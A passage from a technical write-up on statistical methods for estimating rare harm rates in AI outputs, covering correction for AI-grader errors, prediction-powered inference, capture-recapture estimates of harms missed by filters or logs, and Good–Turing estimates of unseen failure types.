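*AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, applies this correction to the rates it reports. It estimates their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times from randomly redrawn data. The bootstrap redraws both the human-annotated set and the model's responses, so the intervals reflect uncertainty from both.

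### Using bounds on the error rates

Shen and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates together with the harm rate, instead of fixing them at single values. They combine a small set of items that have both human and AI labels with a much larger set that has only AI labels. They then use maximum likelihood to find the harm rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make all these labels most probable. They restrict the error rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled set.

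For example, if an AI grader caught 9 of 10 harmful items and wrongly marked 5 of 490 harmless ones as harmful, the search would keep the sensitivity between about 71% and 94% and the false positive rate between about 0.7% and 1.8%. These ranges narrow as people label more items.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, using one to estimate how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and the other to estimate how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Setting separate bounds for items grouped by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the responses. A 30% reduction in squared error makes a typical error about 16% smaller, so the gains are useful but modest. They were largest when human labels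 were scarce.

If the bounds exclude the true error rates, the method's estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator collects. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, nearly all of this bias comes from the bound on the false positive rate. At a harm rate of 0.2%, a small mistake in that bound biases the estimate 499 times as much as an equal mistake in the bound on sensitivity.

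The bounds are also unlikely to help in the example of the 100,000 conversations. The reported rate of 1.198% lies within the range of 0.7% to 1.8%, so every marked conversation could be a false positive.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity at all. An AI grader labels every item, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and people label a random sample. Then

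estimated rate = average AI label on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample.

Suppose people label 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations. A typical sample contains 20 harmful conversations, and the AI grader marks those 20 and about 100 harmless ones as harmful. The harm rate in the sample is 0.2% by the human labels and 1.2% by the AI grader's, so the human rate minus the AI rate is −1 percentage point. Adding this difference to the AI grader's rate of 1.198% for all 100,000 conversations gives about 0.2%.

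The idea predates AI, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. Its main advantage is that it assumes nothing about the AI grader's quality. A bad grader widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the AI labels / *N*),

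where *n* is the size of the human-labelled sample and *N* is the number of items with AI labels. If the two labels nearly always agree, the differences vary little and the interval is narrow.

However, the AI grader can make the estimate worse when the harm is rare. The table compares two harm rates, with the same grader and the same 10,000 human labels.

| True harm rate | Human labels alone | Prediction-powered estimate |
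|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | ± 0.78 points | ± 0.31 points |
| 0.2% | ± 0.09 points | ± 0.21 points |

At the lower rate, the sample contains five times as many false positives as harmful conversations. The number of false positives varies by chance from sample to sample, and this adds more noise than the AI labels remove.

A later version called PPI++ avoids that loss by giving the AI labels an adjustable weight. In the notation of Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

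human average on the sample + λ × (AI average on all items − AI average on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI grader. At the 0.2% harm rate, the best λ is about 0.15, which narrows the interval only from ± 0.088 points, using human labels alone, to ± 0.081 points.

#### A sample of flagged items

Prediction-powered inference fails if people label only items that a filter flagged, because that sample doesn't represent the whole population. Suppose an AI grader reads all 100,000 conversations. It marks the 140 harmful conversations that the filter flagged, misses the 60 that the filter discarded, and makes no false positives. Its measured rate is 0.14%, while the true rate is 0.2%.

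If experts label only the flagged conversations, they will agree with the AI grader on every one. The average difference between their labels and the grader's will be zero, so the "corrected" rate will still be 0.14%, and the correction's statistical guarantee won't apply. If experts labeled a random sample of all conversations, their rate would on average be 0.06 percentage points higher than the grader's, and the correction would restore the true rate of 0.2%.

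The failure is easier to notice if the evaluator uses the filter's own flags as the AI labels. The filter flagged 2.136% of conversations, but only 6.6% of the flagged ones were harmful. The average difference among flagged conversations is −93.4 points, and adding it to the 2.136% flag rate gives an estimated harm rate of about −91%.

The evaluator can still label flagged items more often than discarded ones by weighting the differences as in a discard audit.

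### Whether error rates transfer

Evaluators often measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them, since human labels are expensive. Whether this works depends on the correction method. Lee and colleagues simulated graded items with a true rate of 50% and calibration sets with rates from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased because it uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which need not change with the share of harmful items. The prediction-powered estimate was biased because it uses the average difference between human and AI labels, which does depend on that share.

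That advantage depends on the assumption that the grader is as accurate on the new items as on the calibration set. The correction for the Claude filter's losses relied on the same assumption. Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* explains why it may fail. If a grader finds widely viewed or high-risk posts harder to judge, a validation set collected for convenience will give the wrong error rates for an estimate weighted by views.

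#### Longer tasks

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, examine this assumption for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some agents produce longer trajectories (records of their actions and the results) than others, so a grader that is less accurate on long trajectories will have different error rates for different agents, even if it can't identify the agent.

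Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI graders on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks with expert labels. The graders recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. When the analysts corrected each agent's success rate using the graders' error rates on the other agents, the corrected rates were off by −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they point out that it does not prove length caused the decline.

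They also derive the size of the error. For a harm rate *p*, a calibration set with sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, and new items on which the true values are *s*′ and *f*′, the corrected rate is off by

[*p*(*s*′ − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(*f*′ − *f*)] / (*s* − *f*).

If the true harm rate is 0.2% and the judge has perfect sensitivity, but its false positive rate is 1.1% instead of the 1% measured in the calibration set, the corrected rate will be about 0.3%. For a rare harm, a slight change in the judge's error rates between the calibration set and the new data can therefore distort the estimate as much as using a very small calibration set, and a larger calibration set would not reduce this error.

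In a benchmark of four partly simulated agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the standard correction the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration population. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, their 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. A second method, which used human labels on a random sample of each agent's own trajectories, had a bias below 0.3 points, and its intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. It resembles prediction-powered inference, with weights for unequal chances of selection.

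An evaluator could measure separate error rates for each kind of trajectory, but that takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and a group qualified only if it had five calibration labels of each outcome. With 600 labels, the qualifying groups contained only 21% of the trajectories of interest. With 4,800 labels, those groups contained 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the trajectories reduced the average error to about 2 points.

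#### Reporting a set of values

When the calibration set doesn't cover some of the items, Ameur and colleagues propose reporting the full range of rates compatible with the data, much like the range for a filter whose discarded items nobody has checked. In their example, 20% of trajectories had no coverage, so the range was 20 percentage points wide, from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true success rate was 52.5%. An estimate that applied error rates from short trajectories to the rest gave 43.1%, below the range.

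For rare harms, this range is valid but usually too wide to be useful. If 5% of conversations are in languages missing from the calibration set and the covered conversations contribute 0.2 points of harm, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.2%. The evaluator can narrow the range by using outside knowledge to limit the harm rate in the missing languages. If experts were confident that at most 1% of those conversations were harmful, the upper end would fall to 0.25%. But a small random sample of conversations in those languages would be better evidence than the experts' judgment.

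#### Comparisons between models

Using a single calibration set for two models can also bias the comparison between them. Fiedler shows that this bias grows as Youden's index falls, because the correction divides by the index. In a simulation where the models' true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points, the index was 0.3 for one model and varied for the other. When the gap between the indexes reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

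Fiedler found gaps of this size in real data. The AI grader Mistral Large had an index of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison on those questions, sharing the calibration produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model before sharing a calibration, which reduces the saving from sharing.

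Correcting each condition separately avoids this bias but can be very imprecise. In one test from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the difference between two conditions was 11.3 percentage points according to an automatic scorer and 7.0 according to the study's main AI rater. Separate corrections reduced the scorer's figure to 3.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Measured against the rater's figure, the corrections replaced a 4.3-point overestimate with a 3.8-point underestimate.

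#### When correction makes a trend worse

In the largest of these tests, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared AI toxicity labels with crowd workers' ratings of 1.25 million comments on news articles. One question was whether comments become more toxic deeper in a chain of replies. The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5's.

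Haiku was more likely to label non-toxic comments as toxic when they addressed someone directly. It mislabeled 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Deeper replies address other people more often, so Haiku's false positives increased with depth. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person, about two-thirds of this increase disappeared.

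The standard correction more than doubled Haiku's false trend, from a rise of 0.93 points per level to 2.02. False positives that are equally common at every depth do not affect a slope, so the correction divides the slope by the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, here about 0.46.

Yue and Vance repeated this test for 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and pattern, with 500 simulations each. In every simulation they estimated the error rates from 2,000 randomly chosen human labels. Correction moved the result further from the truth in 56% of the 441 combinations where the formula gave an answer. In the median combination, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 0% of the time.

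These results concern slopes and ratios. The correction would still give roughly the right overall share of toxic comments if the error rates came from a random sample of the same comments. It gets the trend wrong because it uses a single pair of error rates, averaged over comments at every depth. An evaluator who wants to compare months, languages or user groups therefore needs human labels from each one. Yue and Vance found that about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise when they were placed where they most affected the trend and weighted by their chances of selection.

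### When direct human grading is better

If experts have to label a calibration set anyway, they could use the same time to grade a random sample and ignore the AI grader. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out which option needs fewer human labels for the same precision. If AI labels are free and unlimited, the ratio is

labels for direct grading / labels for calibration = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)² / [*p*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *p*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]².

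The AI grader saves human work only if this ratio is above 1. The table gives the ratio for a grader with 90% sensitivity.

| False positive rate | Harm rate 20% | Harm rate 0.2% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 1.6 |
| 0.01% | 28 | 14 |

For a harm that affects one conversation in five, an AI grader with a 1% false positive rate reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 6.5. For a harm that affects one in 500, calibrating the same grader takes about six times as many human labels as having people grade conversations directly. As a rough guide, the AI grader helps with a rare harm only if its false positive rate is below the harm rate.

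The table favors the AI grader because the formula assumes the evaluator already has harmful items for the calibration set. At a harm rate of 0.2%, people would have to read about 500 random conversations to find each harmful one. If the calibration set is a plain random sample, the figure of 14 falls to about 6. Taking harmful examples from the flagged items would be quicker, but these may be easier to recognize than other harmful items, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

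Choi and colleagues tested their formula on multiple-choice exams, where the right answers are known. Eight AI models judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and test-taker on each exam. Using the AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on a text exam and in none on an exam with images.

High accuracy did not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with a ratio of 1.45.

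Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven AI graders beat using the human labels directly. Stronger graders came closer, and on an easier benchmark GPT-4.1-mini reduced the number of human labels needed. AI graders may therefore become worth using as models improve, though for rare harms they mainly need to produce fewer false positives.

AI verdicts also cost money. In Choi and colleagues' six favorable pairs, the AI judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. By the same method, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would save money on a harm with a 0.2% rate only if a human label cost at least 43 times as much as an AI verdict. Having an expert read a long conversation could easily cost that much.

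Easily obtained scores can still help evaluators who choose direct grading. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated people checking 200 of them. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when they took equal numbers from each group. The model's confidence did not have to be accurate for this to work, because it only determined which answers people checked.

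## Estimating missed harms from the overlap of several filters

To estimate how much harm a filter missed, an evaluator can also run a second filter over the same material and compare the harmful items each one found. Probably few harmful items remain if the two sets are nearly the same, and many if they mostly differ. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch already carry a mark.

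### The two-list estimate

Suppose a keyword filter and a small model each search the same conversations, and a perfect grader reads everything that either one flags. The grader confirms 600 harmful conversations on the keyword filter's list and 500 on the small model's list, with 400 on both. Together, the filters have found 700 different harmful conversations.

The small model caught 400 of the keyword filter's 600 finds, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all harmful conversations, its own 500 finds are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 750. In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ confirmed items with *m* in common,

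estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It implies that both filters missed the same 50 conversations. The evaluator can also get this number by multiplying the numbers of finds unique to each filter and dividing by the number they share: 200 × 100 / 400 = 50.

The estimate is unstable when the lists share few items. Lists of 12 and 10 give a total of 60 if they share two items and 40 if they share three, and the formula fails if they share none. Douglas Chapman's version from 1951 corrects for small counts:

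estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

It gives 47 for two shared items, 35 for three and 142 for none. For the longer lists it gives 750, the same as the simpler formula. Its variance is approximately

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)),

which puts the 95% interval for the 750 at 731 to 769.

The calculation requires a record of which filters flagged each item. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that factory inspectors who record only their separate totals can't use capture-recapture, because they don't know how many defects they both found. Evaluators who run filters in sequence have a similar problem, because if the second filter sees only the items the first one flagged, it can't find any that the first one missed.

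### What the estimate assumes

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) lists three usual assumptions of capture-recapture: the population stays the same throughout, the lists are independent, and every member of the population has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The evaluator must also match items correctly between lists and keep false positives off them.

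A fixed population is easy to arrange when both filters search the same stored conversations. Matching is easy too if every conversation has an identification number. Matching incident reports is much harder because two databases may describe the same event in different words. If the evaluator missed 20 of the 400 matches between the two filters' results, the estimate would rise from 750 to 789.

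False finds also tend to raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in ecology, where errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. The ghosts lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision, so a precision of 80% makes the estimate 25% too high. In the example with the two filters, if the grader wrongly confirmed 50 harmless conversations on each list, with none on both lists, these 100 false finds would add 144 to the estimate, raising it to 894.

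The estimated total can depend heavily on what counts as a find. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched 2,000 randomly chosen betting markets on the website Polymarket for references to African or Latin American countries. A keyword filter found 49, a classifier that judges meaning found 56, and 30 were on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 91, compared with the 75 that the two methods found together. But of the 26 markets that only the classifier found, 24 were about sports or otherwise out of scope. If those 24 are excluded and all the others count, the estimate falls to 52.

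The remaining assumptions, independence and equal chances, are the hardest to satisfy. Only one of the two filters needs to have the same chance of catching every harmful conversation, as long as its misses are otherwise unrelated to the other filter's. Few filters come close to having equal chances, because some harmful conversations are much easier to recognize than others.

### Shared blind spots

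Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful. Half are easy to recognize, and each filter catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, and each filter catches 10%.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by each filter | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Found by both | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| Found by neither | 5 | 405 | 410 |

The estimate is 500 × 500 / 410 = 610, which is 20 more than the 590 that the filters found. The filters actually missed 410, so the true total is 1,000. The 95% interval runs from 599 to 620, so the evaluator would report a precise estimate that is almost 40% too low.

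Neither filter influences the other in this example, and their misses are independent within each group. The error arises because 90% of the conversations each filter finds are easy. Testing one filter on the other's finds therefore gives a sensitivity of 82% instead of the true 50%.

If the evaluator could separate the two groups, the formula would give the right answer for each: 450 × 450 / 405 = 500 for the easy conversations and 50 × 50 / 5 = 500 for the hard ones. This works only if the evaluator knows something that predicts difficulty, such as the language of the conversation. The estimate for the hard group would be very imprecise, since it depends on just five conversations that both filters found.

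Filters trained on similar data are likely to have this problem, because they all learn to recognize common insults and blatant requests but do badly on new slang or indirect manipulation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading language models from seven families judge the same items. The models made many of the same errors, so together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

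A test on software flaws illustrates how uneven difficulty can be. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten inexpensive models search for 95 known security flaws, with four attempts each. In the main version of the test, each model found between 38 and 65 flaws. All ten found the same 21, and all ten missed another 11. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected numbers would have been about 0.2 flaws found by all ten and about 0.03 missed by all ten.

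Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in code written in C, so difficulty was partly predictable. All ten models used the same prompts and supporting software, which may have made their results more alike. But the test may also understate how many flaws every model misses. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, whose own AI system originally found all 95 flaws, so any flaw that AI systems cannot find would be missing from the test.

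Systems that share software can miss the same cases even when their models differ. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four systems that search company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements. An estimated one in eight of the filings that contain such a limit were missed by all four. The researchers found these misses through a discard audit, in which other models read a random sample of the filings where no system had found anything. The misses in the sample, which the overlap between the systems could not have revealed, came from rules all four shared, such as which passages to show the model.

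Harm that no filter can catch does not affect the estimate. If 300 more harmful conversations were added to the 1,000, all in a language that neither filter can process, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 610.

Filters that look for different things cause the opposite error, an overestimate. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the lexicon and the moderation classifier flagged few of the same messages, so the two-list formula would give about 162,000 hostile messages, 3.6 times as many as the two detectors flagged. That estimate would be meaningless, partly because nobody had confirmed that the flagged messages were hostile.

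### Repairs and what they assume

#### Limits on the dependence

Sun and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with a limit on how strongly the lists depend on each other. They measure dependence with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that one filter catches an item when the other has caught it with the odds when the other has missed it. The number of missed items is then

odds ratio × (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both.

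An odds ratio of 1 means the filters are independent and gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In the example with lists of 600 and 500, an evaluator who believed the odds ratio was between 1 and 4 would report 50 to 200 missed conversations, for a total of 750 to 900. Sun and colleagues also widen such ranges to allow for sampling error. They used the method to estimate how many people in Brussels inject drugs.

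The upper limit is hard to choose. In the example with easy and hard conversations, the true odds ratio is about 21. An evaluator who set the limit at 4 would report a total between 610 and 669, still far below the true total of 1,000. The evaluator could measure the odds ratio on a test set of known harmful items, but would then have to assume that it also holds for real conversations. A more cautious option is to assume only that the odds ratio is at least 1, which makes the Lincoln–Petersen estimate a lower limit.

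#### Three or more filters

A third filter lets the evaluator estimate some of the dependence from the data. Stephen Fienberg proposed log-linear models for this purpose in 1972. They describe the logarithm of each count (such as the number of items that only filters 1 and 2 found) as a sum of effects for single filters and for combinations of filters. The most flexible version for three filters allows every pair to be dependent, but assumes that the dependence between any two is the same whether or not the third filter found the item. The number of missed items is then

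The estimated number of harms missed by all three filters is (found by all three × only by 1 × only by 2 × only by 3) / (only by 1 and 2 × only by 1 and 3 × only by 2 and 3).

If a third filter with the same error rates searches the 1,000 easy and hard conversations, all three filters find 365 of them. Each pair finds 45 that the third misses, and each filter finds 45 alone. The formula gives exactly the right number of missed conversations, 365, but only because the example is symmetrical, with equal groups and sensitivities of 90% and 10%. The next table includes two populations without that symmetry. Each filter again has a 90% chance of catching an easy conversation, and the true total is 1,000 in every row.

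| Harmful conversations | Found by at least one filter | Log-linear estimate | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 easy, 500 hard (10% caught) | 635 | 1,000 | 680 |
| 500 easy, 500 very hard (2% caught) | 529 | 544 | 534 |
| 200 easy, 800 hard (10% caught) | 417 | 3,800 | 606 |

The log-linear estimate can therefore be far too low or far too high. Evaluators often leave some of the dependence between filters out of the model to get a narrower interval. Fienberg recommended using the fewest terms that fit the data, but warned that too few would bias the estimate.

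Another approach models the easy and hard groups directly and assumes that the filters are independent within each group. According to *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021), such a model needs at least twice as many lists (here, filters) as groups. An evaluator would need at least four filters for two levels of difficulty, and six for three.

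#### Chao's lower bound

Anne Chao's 1987 method addresses unequal chances of capture by estimating a minimum instead of the total. For *t* filters, let *f*₁ be the number of items that exactly one filter found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. Then

missed items ≥ ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

The reasoning is that items found by only one filter resemble those that every filter missed. In the first row of the table, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both 135, so at least 45 conversations are missing and the total is at least 680. The bound is correct in all three rows, but in the second it is only slightly higher than the number already found.

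The formula assumes that the filters have similar sensitivities and that, for any single item, their misses are independent. False finds can also distort its estimate, because one filter's mistake usually adds to *f*₁. Snyk, a software security company, notes that language models reviewing code can vary between runs and over-report related concerns. An evaluator who treated repeated runs of one model as separate lists would have to confirm each find before applying the formula.

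#### An assumption that data cannot test

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show why no statistical model can remove the problem. The lists cover only items that at least one filter found, so the evaluator has to assume some relationship between found and missed items to estimate the rest. Two models can fit the lists equally well and still give completely different totals, so a good fit does not show that the total is right. Fienberg acknowledged in 1972 that "we have no way of checking this assumption."

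Their main example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists contained 4,400 victims. Three came from separate sets of interviews with refugees and the fourth from exhumation reports. The original analysis used a log-linear model. When fitted with all the interactions it allows, this model gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume that two of the interview lists were independent, because the two organizations had worked in similar areas and hadn't tried to include or avoid each other's witnesses. That assumption gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

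They then tested how much the result depends on independence. If victims on one list had somewhat higher odds of being on the other (an odds ratio of about 1.4), the estimate would rise to 12,942. They recommend that researchers use their knowledge of how the lists were compiled to justify assuming independence, and publish no estimate if they cannot. For AI filters, a justification would have to explain why the harms one filter misses are no harder than average for the other to catch.

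### Actions missing from an AI agent's logs

The most detailed recent test of capture-recapture on AI systems is Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026). Auditors rely on logs to see what actions an AI agent took, such as editing records or sending messages, but logs can lose entries when software fails. Theodoro tested whether the overlap between several incomplete logs shows how many actions are missing from all of them.

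Theodoro built a system that replayed recorded agent sessions and kept a separate, complete count of the actions to check the results against. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions. Two telemetry logs recorded actions as they happened, but Theodoro shut down their forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds during each run. The third record, the end state left by the agent's work, missed about 40% of the actions, mostly because the agent later overwrote or undid them. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in none of the three records.

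The estimate used the two-list formula, with the combined telemetry logs as one list and the end state as the other. Theodoro widened the interval because an outage removes many entries together. Of 300 planned runs, 23 failed technical checks, such as a rule against late calls. In 269 of the remaining 277 runs (97%), the 95% interval contained the true number of actions. The typical error was about four actions.

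If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the success rate is 269 of 300 (90%), which no longer clearly meets the 90% standard that Theodoro set in advance. But 20 of the excluded runs had full records, and the interval was correct in 19 of them. The result comes from a single test system, and the runs were not fully independent because many reused the same sessions.

Without the end state, the interval from the two telemetry logs contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The same outage had removed entries from both logs, so their overlap gave little information about the entries missing from both.

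Theodoro also simulated losses in complete logs to see what else makes the estimate fail.

| Simulated problem | 95% intervals that contained the true count |
|---|---:|
| Entries lost one at a time, with exact matching | 95% |
| Agents used a tool whose individual actions no log listed | 76% |
| Logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time | 56% |
| Entries matched by what the action did, in one of two settings | 40% |
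| Loss a fifth higher for actions that the end state could not show | 18.7% |

The last problem most resembles a filter's blind spots, because the loss depended on the kind of action. The intervals were barely wider than in the first row, so an auditor would have had no warning. Even when the extra loss was a tenth, only 65% of the intervals contained the true count.

Harm filters probably resemble this last case more than the successful test. An outage removes whatever is passing through at the time, however easy it would be to find elsewhere. A filter misses conversations because of what they contain, and the same content may cause the next filter to miss them too. The odds ratio needed to make the estimate exactly right was 21 in the example with easy and hard conversations. In the successful test, the median was 1.04, and half of the runs were between 0.83 and 1.29.

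Two classifiers that read the same text are likely to miss the same harms, so it is better to pair a classifier with a different kind of evidence, such as user complaints or, for a coding agent, a check for files that have disappeared. Even then, both lists can miss the same cases. Users rarely complain about a chatbot that has persuaded them of something false, and a text classifier may also have difficulty with those conversations.

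### Software inspections and audits by AI

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since at least 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as a separate list and used the overlap to estimate how many defects remained before coding began. Håkan Petersson and colleagues reviewed the first decade of this research in 2004. Theodoro cites both papers as evidence that the method fails when inspectors' findings depend on one another. This can happen when inspectors all notice the same obvious mistakes, just as filters can all catch the same blatant harm.

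Two projects from 2026 apply the method to language models. Theodoro reports that Daishiro Hirashima used it to estimate how complete an AI security audit of a web application was. The AI examined the application from several angles and produced one list for each. Parit Kansal used AI judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. Kansal's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors the judges had found.

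### Estimating unseen types of failure

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know whether testing has missed an entire kind of failure, such as an agent deleting backups, rather than how many cases it has missed. Ecologists have a similar question about species that nobody has yet observed. The Good–Turing estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is

chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / items examined.

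Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 random responses and finds 25 types of failure, nine of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next response will show a new type of failure is 9 / 10,000, or 0.09%. Items that appear only once or twice indicate that many equally rare items have not appeared at all. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) explains this principle and uses a related method to estimate how much language models know but have not yet expressed.

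The estimate has a mathematical guarantee, but a weak one for rare failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a version in which, for *N* random samples, the error is at most

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*) / *N*)

with a probability of at least 1 − *γ*. For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, that is 5.1 percentage points, which is more than 50 times the estimate of 0.09%. The typical error is much smaller.

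Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a tighter upper limit on the chance of a new failure type in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The limit remains valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until it is low enough and then stop. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 types of failure. In 97.3% of simulations of up to 3,000 sessions, the limit stayed above the true chance throughout.

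Filtering causes the same problem for these estimates as for a harm rate. If experts grade only flagged responses, types of failure that the filter can't recognize never appear, so the estimate leaves them out. Li and colleagues therefore require that every failure have some chance of being checked against the correct label, even if an automatic labeler has marked the session as harmless.

They also compared how many sessions and correct labels were needed to show that the chance of a new failure type was below 10%. When every session received a correct label, this took 3,045 sessions on average. When an automatic labeler judged every session and only a random portion also received correct labels, it took 8,943 sessions but only 896 correct labels. The second method suits evaluators whose main expense is expert grading.

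None of these figures accounts for how serious an unseen failure would be. Li and colleagues note that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected damage if an extremely rare failure could cause unlimited harm.

### Comparison with a discard audit

The earlier discard audit lets us compare the two methods with the same amount of grading. A filter had flagged 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, 800 of the flagged conversations were harmful, and the evaluator then graded 10,000 random discards. Suppose 1,196 of the million conversations are harmful. Instead of auditing the discards, the evaluator could run a second filter and grade 10,000 conversations that it flags and the first filter did not. Suppose the second filter also catches 800 harmful conversations, including those the first filter caught.

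| How the evaluator uses 10,000 more gradings | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random discards | 1,196 | 908 to 1,814 |
| Second filter, with independent misses | 1,196 | 1,163 to 1,230 |
| Second filter, with shared blind spots | 882 | 876 to 887 |

In the last row, each filter catches 95% of 800 easy conversations and 10% of 396 hard ones. The second filter gives a much narrower interval than the audit in both cases, but when the filters share blind spots, that interval is far from the true value. The evaluator cannot tell from the two lists which case applies. The audit's interval is wide, but its accuracy does not depend on how the filters make mistakes.

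The second filter is a better choice than the audit for an evaluator who mainly wants more examples of harmful conversations. It finds 265 additional ones if its misses are independent of the first filter's, and 74 if it tends to miss the same conversations as the first filter. The audit finds about four.

An evaluator can run both filters and then grade a random sample of the conversations that neither flagged. If the filters had shared blind spots, they would leave 322 harmful conversations among about 980,000, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about three of them. Finding even one would suggest that the estimate of eight remaining harmful conversations was much too low.

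A random sample can also serve as one of the lists in the capture-recapture formula. Every harmful conversation has the same chance of being in it, so the sample is independent of any filter. In a random 10,000 of all 1,000,000 conversations, the grader might find 12 harmful ones, 8 of which the first filter had also flagged. Since that filter found 800 harmful conversations in total, the formula gives 800 × 12 / 8 = 1,200. This is the same as dividing 800 by the filter's sensitivity in the sample, 8/12. The estimate is as imprecise as others based on a dozen cases.

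Capture-recapture is most useful when nobody can draw a random sample. No one has a complete list of AI incidents to sample from, but researchers could estimate the total by comparing the incidents in news databases with those that users describe on social media. They would have to match the reports by hand and account for dramatic incidents being more likely to appear in both places. Incidents that nobody noticed would be missing from both, so the estimate would at best be a lower limit.
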